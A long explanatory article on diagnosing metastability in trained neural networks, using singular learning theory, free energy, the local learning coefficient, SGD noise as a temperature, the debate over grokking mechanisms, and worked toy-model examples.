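# How to tell whether a trained neural network is metastable

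## What it means for a trained network to be metastable

A physical system is metastable when it stays for a long time in a state other than its most stable one. Clean water can remain liquid well below freezing, and diamond at room temperature turns into graphite too slowly to notice. Neural networks can get stuck in a similar way. Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, to lower the loss, which measures its errors on the training data. Eventually the loss usually stops falling. The network may then have reached the solution favoured by its data and the randomness of training, so that more training will change little, or it may be in a worse solution that it would leave if training continued for longer.

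The loss curve of a single run can look the same whether or not the network is metastable. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained very small networks on a task with two features to learn, always with the same learning rate, batch size and penalty on large weights. A network that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). A network that started from weights produced by a stronger penalty had only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other. At epoch 1,000, both curves were flat. The trapped network had the higher error, but that helps identify it only if we already know that a lower error is attainable, and on a real task we usually don't.

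Sometimes even the level of the training loss doesn't show that a network is metastable. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, until its test accuracy suddenly rises. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo a prime number, a standard task for producing grokking. Averaged over 100 random seeds, training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once and stayed there while accuracy on held-out examples was still poor. The training loss was already close to zero before the held-out accuracy rose.

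### Phases and their free energy

Much of the vocabulary for describing these cases comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over more than twenty years. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. It starts with a distribution called the prior and reweights each setting by how probable it makes the training data, which gives the posterior. If L(w) is the average loss per sample at weights w, measured as a negative log probability, then after n samples the posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density times exp(−nL(w)). Differences in loss therefore matter more as n grows.

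Nearly all neural networks are singular, meaning that many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Classical statistics assumes that different settings compute different functions, so its usual formulas for the posterior fail for these networks.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, divided the space of weights into regions, each with its own lowest-loss point, and compared the regions' posterior probabilities. A phase is such a region, chosen so that the networks in it solve the task in the same way. In Ersoy and Wiesner's task, the networks that have learned one feature form one phase and those that have learned both form another. A phase usually surrounds a single critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

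The free energy of a phase is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight. The phase with the lower free energy has the larger share of the posterior, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. For large n, Watanabe's theory gives an approximation that Chen and colleagues write as

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

Here L is the loss at the best point of the phase, λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), and log is the natural logarithm. TheL and λ terms leave a remainder, c, which includes the effect of the prior and some terms that grow very slowly with n. A phase can therefore have a low free energy because it fits the data well or because its λ is small.

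### The local learning coefficient

The LLC measures how much room there is around a solution. Take the best point of a phase and consider all nearby weights whose loss exceeds the best value by less than a tolerance ε. These weights fill some volume V(ε), which shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent of that shrinkage:

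V(ε) ∝ ε^λ as ε → 0, up to powers of log(1/ε)

λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when an already small tolerance is halved. A solution is simple in this sense if it needs little precision.

Suppose the loss near an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum is a sum of d squares, one for each parameter. The weights within tolerance ε then form a ball of radius √ε. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). The LLC is the exponent, d/2, which is half the number of parameters. If the loss depends on only eight of ten parameters, the LLC drops from 5 to 4.

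A minimum can be more degenerate than free directions alone would make it. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, is zero along both axes. It is below ε where |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂². If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The ε^(1/4) term dominates for small ε, so the LLC is 1/4. The bowl w₁² + w₂² has an area of πε and an LLC of 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the area is 0.76 out of a possible 4 for the degenerate loss and about 0.0003 for the bowl. The logarithms in the definition matter only for some shapes, such as a²b², which Levine (2026) works through in *Math for AI safety* and whose area is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε).

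λ also appears in the free energy, multiplied by log n, because the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about ε = 1/n of the best. Weights with much higher loss contribute almost nothing, since exp(−n × excess loss) is tiny. The weights within this range each have an unnormalized posterior density of about exp(−nL), and together they fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives nL + λ log n. For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained solution rather than computing these volumes, and the sampling methods can themselves go wrong.

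### The sample size at which the preference switches

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so the two can trade places as the data accumulate. Take phase 1, with higher loss and lower LLC, and phase 2, with lower loss and higher LLC. Their free energies are equal when

n(L₁ − L₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) log n + (c₂ − c₁)

The left side is what phase 2 gains by fitting better, and the right side is what it loses by needing more precision. If the constants are equal, this becomes

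n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

Since n / log n keeps rising once n is above 3, only one crossing matters, and it is the critical sample size. The posterior favours the simpler phase below this size and the more accurate phase above it.

In an invented example, phase 1 has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 5, phase 2 has a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 7, and both constants are zero. The two phases have equal free energy when n / log n = 2/0.01 = 200, which gives n ≈ 1,457.

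| Training samples | Free energy of phase 1 | Free energy of phase 2 | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 181.1 | 188.5 | about 1,700 to 1 for phase 1 |
| 1,457 | 473.5 | 473.5 | even |
| 3,000 | 940.0 | 926.0 | over a million to 1 for phase 2 |

With 3,000 samples, a loss difference of 0.01 is enough to determine whether a network is metastable, but with 500 samples it is far too small. Many practitioners would attribute a difference of this size to noise.

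The constants are the main weakness of such calculations. If c₂ exceeds c₁ by 3, the crossing in the example moves from 1,457 to about 1,799. Chen and colleagues found similar relative shifts in their own model when they included the prior's contribution, and they warn that predictions of a switch at small n are very sensitive to such terms. The formula is also an approximation for large n, so whether n is large enough needs to be checked in each case.

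Some pairs of phases never switch. If phase 2 has the lower loss, the lower LLC and the lower constant, it has the lower free energy at every n. If two phases fit the training data equally well, the loss terms cancel, and the phase with the lower LLC has the lower free energy at any large n. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a case of this, in which the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have nearly zero training loss and the generalizing one has the smaller LLC. Their LLC estimates, which used only training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples climbed.

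### Equilibrium, metastable, and the difference from slow

The equilibrium phase is the phase with the lowest free energy. A metastable phase holds a network for a long time even though another phase has lower free energy. A region's free energy depends on the distribution over weights, so using either term requires stating the distribution. It could be the posterior for the given dataset or the distribution that training would settle into if it ran forever.

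In the invented example, a network in phase 1 is in equilibrium under the posterior for 500 samples. If the dataset has 3,000 samples, the same weights put the network in a disfavoured phase, and it is metastable if training keeps it there for long. A network can also be metastable in the phase with the lower loss, as when it stays in phase 2 for a long time with 500 samples.

The free energies of two phases do not determine how long a network takes to move from one to the other. Free energy is a sum over a region, and nearly all of the sum comes from weights close to the best point. Weights on the ridge between the phases have a high loss and contribute almost nothing to either sum. Doubling the height of the ridge would therefore leave both free energies practically unchanged, but might make the crossing take a thousand times longer. The rise in loss or free energy on the way from one phase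 to the other is called the barrier, and it cannot be found by comparing the two solutions.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the time to a transition from the free-energy difference alone, without the barrier. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada took the slope of the fitted line as consistent with the hypothesis, but the points scattered widely around it. In a second experiment, with 60 tiny autoencoders, even the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions. Both tests are weak, because the first had noisy LLC estimates and the second had few runs. Still, they give no reason to expect that a large free-energy difference makes for a fast transition, and Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as the next step.

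Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions, in which the posterior's preference switches from one phase to another as n grows, from dynamical transitions, in which a network moves between phases during training at a fixed n. They point out that a Bayesian transition need not show up in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. In their toy autoencoder, whose solutions look like polygons, the main Bayesian transition never appeared in a training run. They conjecture the converse, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two phases.

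That conjecture has led to much further work. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use a shifting tradeoff between loss and complexity to explain why some transformers (the architecture behind language models) first learn a general method and later drop it for one specialized to their training tasks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on a training run as its own small Bayesian model. All of this work still depends on a conjecture. Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's co-authors, told the interviewer Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the step from more samples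 to more training is not rigorously justified, and that researchers make the prediction and then check whether it holds. In September 2026, Levine still considered it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions as the posterior does.

### Noise as a temperature

Networks do sometimes escape a metastable phase, and the usual explanation is noise. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step, SGD computes the gradient on a random batch of B samples, multiplies it by the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights. The batch gradient equals the gradient on the full dataset plus a random error, which has a variance proportional to 1/B because it is averaged over B samples. Multiplying by η gives each step a random kick with variance proportional to η²/B. SGD needs a number of steps proportional to 1/η to travel a given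 distance downhill, so the kicks that accumulate on the way have a total variance proportional to η/B.

This ratio of learning rate to batch size acts as a temperature T. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, derive it by approximating SGD, at small learning rates, with the equation physicists use for a particle in a hot fluid. Dividing the learning rate by some factor therefore has the same effect as multiplying the batch size by that factor, as *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) notes. However, momentum, a common addition to SGD, changes the ratio, and *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that temperature governs training only in one region of learning rates and batch sizes, and not above a critical batch size.

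If the noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, a very long run would visit weights w with a frequency proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). This is the formula for the posterior with a flat prior and 1/T in place of n. Each phase therefore also has a free energy under the training process, approximately L/T + λ log(1/T) plus a constant. If the dataset in the invented example has 3,000 samples but T is 1/500, the posterior favours phase 2 by a wide margin, while the idealized training process favours phase 1. A network in phase 1 would then be metastable under the posterior but in equilibrium under the idealized training process. Real SGD follows this idealization only loosely, which is one more reason to say which distribution a claim is about.

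The same picture yields an estimate of the escape time τ, the time that a network spends in a phase before it leaves. At temperature T, the process reaches the top of a ridge less often than the valley floor by a factor of about exp(−barrier/T), so the typical wait for a crossing grows as exp(barrier/T). In logarithms:

ln τ = constant + barrier/T

Chemists know this as the Arrhenius law, and Kramers derived a version for particles in 1940. The constant depends on how fast the process moves within the phase. The exponential makes waiting times hard to guess. If the barrier is 8 times the temperature, the exponential factor is about 3,000. Halving the learning rate, with the barrier and batch size unchanged, raises the factor to nearly 9 million.

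Ersoy and Wiesner tested the law on their trapped networks at five learning rates, with 50 seeds for each. The logarithm of the escape time was very nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991). This is good evidence that the law holds for one linear network of 170 parameters, over one range of settings.

Kramers's formula is an idealization when applied to SGD in general. It is exact only when the temperature is far below the barrier, as *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) explains. It also needs a barrier, and some plateaus have none. Levine describes how networks made of linear layers can spend long stretches near a saddle, a point from which some direction already leads downhill. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes uniform, constant noise, whereas SGD noise changes with the weights and tends to be strongest where the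 loss is steepest. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that none of the six ordinary training settings it tested, including learning rate and batch size, behaves like a true temperature. Huang and Deng cite a calculation by Mori and colleagues for squared-error losses, where the noise grows with the loss. In that case the effective barrier is the difference in the logarithm of the loss between ridge and valley, so the escape time grows as a power of the ratio of the two losses. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that their networks would still show the straight line in B/η under this correction. However, the slope of that line would no longer measure the rise in the loss itself.

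## Choosing the claim to test

Someone who says that a trained network is not in equilibrium might mean any of five things. They might mean that another phase has higher posterior probability, or that training would eventually leave the present phase if it continued with the same settings. They might mean that the network is moving slowly with no barrier in its way, either across a saddle or plateau or along a set of solutions with equal loss. Or they might mean only that the learning rate has decayed so far that the network can hardly move. The loss curve can look flat in all five cases, but the claims need different tests, and one can be true of a network while another is false.

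| Claim | Observable signature | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior prefers another phase | A known rival solution has lower free energy on the same training data | Whether training would ever reach the rival |
| Training as configured would eventually leave | Copies of the network leave with all settings unchanged; if a barrier holds them, their waiting times vary widely | Which phase the posterior prefers |
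| The network is on a saddle or plateau | After a tiny nudge, the gradient on the full dataset leads away and the loss never rises | How good the next phase is |
| The network is drifting at equal loss | The training loss stays level while the weights keep travelling and held-out accuracy or the LLC slowly changes | Whether the drift ends in a different phase |
| The learning rate has frozen the network | Movement per step shrinks with the learning rate and returns when the rate goes back up | Whether the network would have left at a constant rate |

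Saddles, drift and frozen learning rates are possible explanations for a delay, which is a separate question from whether training eventually leaves. A network on a saddle will usually leave too, but its delay depends on noise differently from the delay of a network behind a barrier. Suppose the loss curves downward from the saddle in one direction, with curvature of size a. Each gradient step multiplies the network's distance from the saddle in that direction by 1 + ηa, where η is the learning rate, so growing from a small distance δ to a distance of 1 takes about ln(1/δ)/(ηa) steps. With η = 0.01 and a = 0.1, that is about 6,900 steps from a distance of 0.001 and 13,800 from a distance of 0.000001, so starting a thousand times closer to the saddle only doubles the wait. For a network behind a barrier, halving the temperature squares the exponential factor in the waiting time.

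A frozen learning rate is easy to overlook because many training schedules lower the rate towards the end. If the rate halves every 1,000 steps, even unlimited further training adds up to only about 1,443 steps at the current rate. The noise also fades, so the network may never leave its phase under its own schedule, even if it would leave quickly at a constant learning rate.

Small movements therefore prove little. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and measured how far its weights moved over each 20 epochs. The distance fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. Because a decaying learning rate could produce the same slowdown, they also compared the path's length with the net distance covered, and measured how similar copies were after training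 separately from the same checkpoint. The path became nearly straight once the network had memorized its training data. This is less surprising than it would be in ordinary training, because each step used the full dataset and the only randomness was a tiny amount of noise that they added as a probe. Their estimate of straightness also depends on the length of the window.

### Why the posterior and the training process can disagree

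One reason for disagreement is that the temperature of training need not match the number of samples. Another is that SGD's noise can die out exactly where the network would need it. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* demonstrates this with two loss functions of only two parameters, each the square of a polynomial Q:

Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ and Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁²

Both losses are zero all along the line w₁ = 0. In both cases the posterior concentrates at the origin as n grows, because the low-loss valley is widest there. With the first polynomial, SGD started on the line and moved towards the origin, slowing down a lot on the way. With the second, 1,000 runs stayed spread out along the line for 5,000 steps, and their distances from the origin did not change.

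Neither case has a barrier, and the difference comes from the noise. A mini-batch gradient here is proportional to the slope of Q times an average that depends on the examples in the batch. On the line, the first polynomial has a slope of w₂² across the line, so the noise keeps pushing the weights off it, and just off the line the gradient has a component towards the origin. The second polynomial has zero slope everywhere on the line, so every mini-batch gradient there is exactly zero and training never moves the weights, even though the posterior puts more probability elsewhere.

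*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) proposes a general relation between the two distributions. It starts from the observation that weights late in training often spread more slowly than an ordinary random walk, whose typical displacement grows as the square root of time. In the paper's model, the weights' typical displacement grows as t^(1/d), with d above 2. Physicists call this sub-diffusion and observe it when particles move through a porous material. The low-loss region corresponds to the pores. The model sets d = 2λ/s, where λ is the LLC and s, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly SGD reaches new volume.

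From this they derive an effective diffusion coefficient, D = ξ^(2−d), where ξ is the length scale over which the model averages out small irregularities. If SGD settles down within a region, its distribution there is

steady state ∝ exp(−L/D)

when one of the model's constants, the friction, equals 1. The diffusion coefficient acts as a temperature. Since the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL), it is also proportional to the prior times the steady state raised to the power nD. If n is 3,000 and D is 1/500, that power is 6. A setting of the weights that SGD favours over another by 2 to 1 would then have posterior odds of 64 to 1 under a flat prior. Statisticians call such a rescaling tempering. Here it varies from place to place, because D depends on the LLC and on how easily SGD moves around, so the steady state also reflects which solutions SGD can reach.

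The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, an LLC that is roughly constant over the region, and the existence of a steady state. The constant LLC is a problem for studying metastability because two competing phases usually have different LLCs. The result therefore describes how SGD spreads out within a phase, not how likely it is to be in one phase rather than the other. The steady state may also fail to exist. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that there is none if the weights are unbounded and the displacement has even a small component that grows linearly with time. They also note that label noise could keep SGD circulating indefinitely.

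Their experiments support the slow spreading better than they support the steady state. A power law fitted the displacement of three small language models over 1,000 further training steps, with an R² of 0.98 and exponents between 0.32 and 0.49, compared with 0.5 for a random walk. For three image classifiers the exponents were 0.004 or less, so they had almost stopped moving. The classifiers' learning rate was only 0.00001 by then, which may explain the standstill more than the landscape does.

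To compare SGD with the posterior, they trained 500 small networks from different random weights to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They sampled the posterior with SGLD and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD put more of its solutions in one cluster than the posterior did, and after tempering the two distributions agreed almost exactly (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009). But they chose ξ by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD solutions, and they started the SGLD sampler from SGD solutions. They used ξ = 0.5, and for any ξ below 1 the formula makes diffusion faster where the LLC is higher, which is the opposite of what their discussion describes. Each network also trained for only 200 epochs, so the clusters' shares may reflect where runs from random weights happen to end up, and no measurement showed networks moving between clusters. For these reasons,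 the agreement is weak evidence that SGD had reached a steady state across phases.

### Drift along sets of equal loss

Large networks often have connected sets of solutions that all fit the training data perfectly. A network's parameters can move along such a set without changing the training loss. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied this motion for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent in continuous time with added random noise. The noise is equally strong in every direction (isotropic) and at every point.

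The loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on both axes, shows where the drift comes from. The low-loss valley around the line w₁ = 0 gets wider as w₂ approaches zero. Noise shakes the network across the valley much faster than the network moves along it. Because there is more room where the valley is wide, the shaking produces an average push in that direction, even though the valley floor is level. In Larsson's informal treatment of this kind of example, the motion along the line approximately follows

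dw₂ = −(2/w₂) dt + √2 dB

where dB is the random part. The push grows without limit near zero, and the network ends up on the other line, w₂ = 0. There the LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2. The network then stays on that line for good.

For general losses, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into strata, grouping points that have the same LLC and the same power of the logarithm in the volume formula. A stratum is more singular if the volume of nearly-as-good parameters around its points shrinks more slowly. As the learning rate goes to zero, the Dirichlet form, which characterizes the dynamics, converges to a separate limit for each stratum, after rescaling and for suitable test functions. Each limit describes random motion that, within the region under study, can leave the stratum only by entering a more singular one. This suggests that training moves through increasingly singular strata until it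 reaches the most singular one connected to its starting point through zero-loss solutions. It would not reach better solutions on a disconnected piece of the set.

Larsson proves the convergence for each stratum, but does not prove that the process itself converges or that the motions on successive strata join into one. The theorem also requires a real-analytic loss, which excludes networks whose activation functions have kinks, such as ReLU. It assumes isotropic noise, which never vanishes, so it does not cover ordinary SGD. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, the runs that stuck to the line did so because their noise vanished there. It is therefore reasonable to expect a pull towards lower LLC in an SGLD run, but for SGD this needs checking in each case.

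The model does give a way to tell drift from escape. By the equation above, the average time to reach the other line from w₂ = 1 is 1/2. In Larsson's scaling, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² training steps, so this drift takes about 5,000 steps at a learning rate η of 0.01 and 20,000 at 0.005. As the learning rate falls, drift slows as a power of η, while escape over a barrier slows exponentially. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, complicates the comparison because it can push a network along a zero-loss set without any noise, in a time inversely proportional to the penalty's strength.

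### The dispute over grokking

Grokking is the best-studied case of a network that stalls and then improves, but researchers disagree about what kind of stall it is. Ersoy and Wiesner interpret it as escape over a barrier, based on escape times in linear networks. *How to explain grokking* (2024) instead describes a random walk through zero-loss solutions, from a narrow region into a wide valley where the network generalizes. On this account, grokking happens sooner with more data because the volume of the initial region shrinks exponentially with the number of training samples.

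*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) models grokking as a competition between minima. In a first-order transition, such as the condensation of water vapour, a second state exists at a distance from the first and takes over when it becomes more favourable. Rubin and colleagues trained two-layer networks to equilibrium with Langevin dynamics, then examined how that equilibrium depends on the settings. In one model, where the target was a linear function plus a small cubic correction, they tracked the overlap between each neuron's incoming weights and the direction that determines the target.

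With strong noise, the negative log probability of this overlap has a single minimum, at zero. As the noise falls, minima near +1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then occupy these new minima while others remain at zero, much as droplets coexist with vapour. In ensembles of 200 networks, the cubic part of the target began to appear in the outputs at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the change was sharper at larger model scales. The measured overlap distributions also matched the theory well.

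This is good evidence for competing minima, but it doesn't involve training time. Rubin and colleagues explicitly treat grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon driven by sample size, noise or network width. Their main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, which they examine separately on finite datasets. The work shows that the preferred state switches as the settings change, but it doesn't measure how long a network with fixed settings stays in a state that isn't preferred.

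Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier directly. They defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weights that have a given training loss and a given test accuracy. They measured it with a sampler that pushes a network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited, so that it eventually covers the whole range. They applied the sampler to one-layer transformers on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67. Two, x + y and x² + y, produce grokking. On the third, x³ + xy² + y, the trained networks never generalized.

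On both grokking tasks, they found no dip in entropy between the memorizing and generalizing networks at low training loss, and the training loss did not have to rise. At low loss, the combinations with the highest entropy generalized well. Test accuracy along this maximum-entropy curve changed continuously with the loss, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump. Trained networks spent a long time far from the curve.

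Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memorizing state is neither an equilibrium nor metastable. They compare it to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves and then relaxes very slowly. In their account, training lowers the loss so fast that the network ends up in a poor arrangement, where small gradients slow further progress. As a check, they held the overall size of the weights fixed, which is known to suppress grokking. The training path then ran close to the maximum-entropy curve.

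Zhang and colleagues say that their results overturn the first-order account, and suggest that different architectures and data explain the conflict. But the two groups also tested different claims. Rubin and colleagues varied the settings and compared equilibria, using a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior as their reference distribution. Zhang and colleagues examined the route between two kinds of network on a fixed dataset, and gave equal weight to all parameters within chosen bounds. Both groups could be right about their own models.

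The entropy measurement is also limited because it groups together all networks with similar loss and accuracy, wherever they lie in weight space. Two networks in the same group may be far apart, with a ridge of high loss between them. A smooth path through the groups therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth path through the weights, so the lack of a dip in entropy is only moderate evidence against a barrier.

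The training runs of Chan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with escape by noise. They used the full dataset at every step and no dropout (the random switching-off of neurons), so their ordinary runs had no randomness after initialization. The networks still grokked after about 3,000 epochs, and adding the tiny probe noise did not visibly change the accuracy curves. Since noise couldn't have pushed the ordinary runs over a barrier, the delay must come from slow movement along a path without one, perhaps driven by weight decay, or from the optimizer, AdamW, whose steps don't always lower the loss. Noise did control the delay in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks, so grokking probably has more than one mechanism.

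Papers also use conflicting terms for the delay before generalization in grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as an escape from a metastable regime because curvature at right angles to the training path grows during the plateau, before the network generalizes. Growing curvature is compatible with a barrier but doesn't establish one. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) calls the delay a stable equilibrium that lasts until enough gradient variance has accumulated, and finds that escape depends on adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. A state that training leaves by itself is not an equilibrium of the whole process, but it can look like one if the description includes the weights and omits the optimizer's running averages, which keep changing while the weights barely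 move.

### Slow relaxation without an energy barrier

A long delay alone is not evidence of a ridge in the loss. Ritort's *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* shows why with a very simple physical system. N particles sit in N boxes, and each empty box lowers the energy by a fixed amount, so the energy is lowest when all the particles are in one box. At each step, a randomly chosen particle tries to move to another box.

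No energy barrier can trap this system. Moving a particle from one occupied box to another usually leaves the energy unchanged, so the system can always reach its lowest energy without its energy ever rising. But as boxes empty, the remaining ones fill up, and emptying another requires many particles to leave it by chance. At zero temperature, Ritort found that the typical time to reach the lowest energy was about 0.39 exp(0.67N) for N particles, with N between 5 and 20. Each extra particle nearly doubles the time, which grows from about 11 units for 5 particles to about 260,000 for 20.

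The system also ages, meaning that it changes more slowly the longer it has been relaxing. Aging therefore doesn't prove that there is an energy barrier either, although researchers often treat it as a sign of glassy behaviour. Chan and colleagues report a similar effect in their transformers.

Ritort's box model relaxes slowly because of an entropy barrier, which means that few moves lead downhill. Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier in their measurements, so the model supports their argument only in part. It shows that relaxation can be slow without an energy barrier, but it doesn't explain a delay with neither kind of barrier. To explain such a delay, they rely on the small gradients.

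Entropy can also distort the measurement of a barrier that does exist. Ritort's relaxation time rises steeply as the temperature falls, but the Arrhenius law fits the curve imperfectly. Over a narrow range of temperatures, such a curve could look like a straight Arrhenius line. In Ersoy and Wiesner's networks, the barrier inferred from escape times was 0.15, about fifty times the smallest rise in loss on any path out. They attribute the difference to entropy and curvature in 170 dimensions. An inferred barrier therefore reflects how hard it is to escape, and may be a poor guide to the height of the loss ridge.

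### What to write down before testing

Before running a test, a practitioner should write down the reference distribution. For a claim about the posterior, this means stating the dataset, the prior and the value of n. For a claim about training, it means stating the distribution that the particular training process would settle into, if there is one.

The claim also depends on the training settings, which include the optimizer and its saved state, the batch size, the weight decay and the rest of the learning-rate schedule. Restarting a checkpoint with a fresh optimizer or a higher learning rate tests a different process. The result may still be useful, but it won't show what the original run would have done.

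A claim that a network will leave its current phase needs a time horizon, such as 50,000 epochs. An idealized noisy process eventually leaves every phase, including the one with the lowest free energy, and later comes back, so without a time horizon the claim could not turn out false.

The last item is the observable that will count as leaving. Training loss is unsuitable for grokking, and distance in weight space is risky because a network's weights can change a lot without changing what it computes. Held-out accuracy or the number of learned features is usually better, with a threshold and a minimum duration chosen in advance so that a brief fluctuation doesn't count. A complete claim might be: "With the saved optimizer state, a constant learning rate of 0.01, batches of 64 and unchanged weight decay, at least 10 of 20 copies of this checkpoint will exceed 90% held-out accuracy within 50,000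 epochs and stay above it for 1,000 more." If only three copies do so, the claim is false for that horizon, even if the solution they found has a much higher posterior probability.

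## Two small networks whose status can be calculated

A test for metastability should give the right answer on a network of known status before anyone trusts it on other networks. This is hard to arrange because, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) explains, the posterior jumps between regions of weights as data accumulate, which makes it difficult to diagnose whether learning has gone wrong. Two published models are small enough for their status to be calculated. Chen and colleagues could sample the posterior of their toy autoencoder directly, and the competing solutions of a linear network with weight decay reduce to a function of one variable.

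### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

The autoencoder takes six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct the original six. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each training example has one nonzero input, picked at random from the six, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

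Each input has its own column of W, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. When two arrows point in similar directions, each input leaks into the other's output, and a negative bias suppresses the weaker leaks. In the 6-gon, six arrows of length 1.32 point to the corners of a regular hexagon, and every bias is −0.62. In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 form a pentagon with biases of −0.28. The sixth arrow is short or zero and its bias is negative, so the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. Another network, the 5⁺-gon, always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input, which is the best constant guess because it is the input's average value.

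For these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, 12 in W and 6 biases. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 such directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. In the 5⁺-gon, changing those three parameters raises the loss, so the LLC is again 8.5.

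| Solution | LLC | Loss | Contribution of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

The last column is half the squared length of the full parameter vector, which is the free-energy penalty for large weights under a standard normal prior.

The input that the 5-gon ignores accounts for 81% of its total loss. That input is active in one example out of six, and the squared error is then 1/3 on average, so it contributes 1/18, or about 0.056.

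### The sample size at which the 6-gon takes over

With the leading terms alone, the 5-gon and 6-gon have equal free energy when

n / log n = (8.5 − 7) / (0.06874 − 0.04819) ≈ 73

which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues add the difference in the prior's contribution, 6.378 − 3.624 ≈ 2.754, and solve

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.754

This gives 601, their published prediction. The constants therefore raise the answer by about a third.

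The tabulated losses are twice the losses that belong in the free energy. The paper's probability model is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the free energy should use half the squared error. Chen and colleagues drop the ½ when they define the loss, so their table gives the full squared error. Restoring the ½ changes both predictions substantially.

| Critical sample size | Leading terms only | With the prior's contribution |
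|---|---|---|
| Loss as tabulated | 445 | 601 |
| Loss halved to match the stated probability model | 1,010 | 1,317 |

To find where the switch actually happens, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain method. For each sample size they generated 10 datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples. They classified each sample by counting the corners of its polygon and its positive biases. This method can assign a network to the wrong phase, so they also grouped the samples by similarity and inspected members of each group. The most common polygon changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

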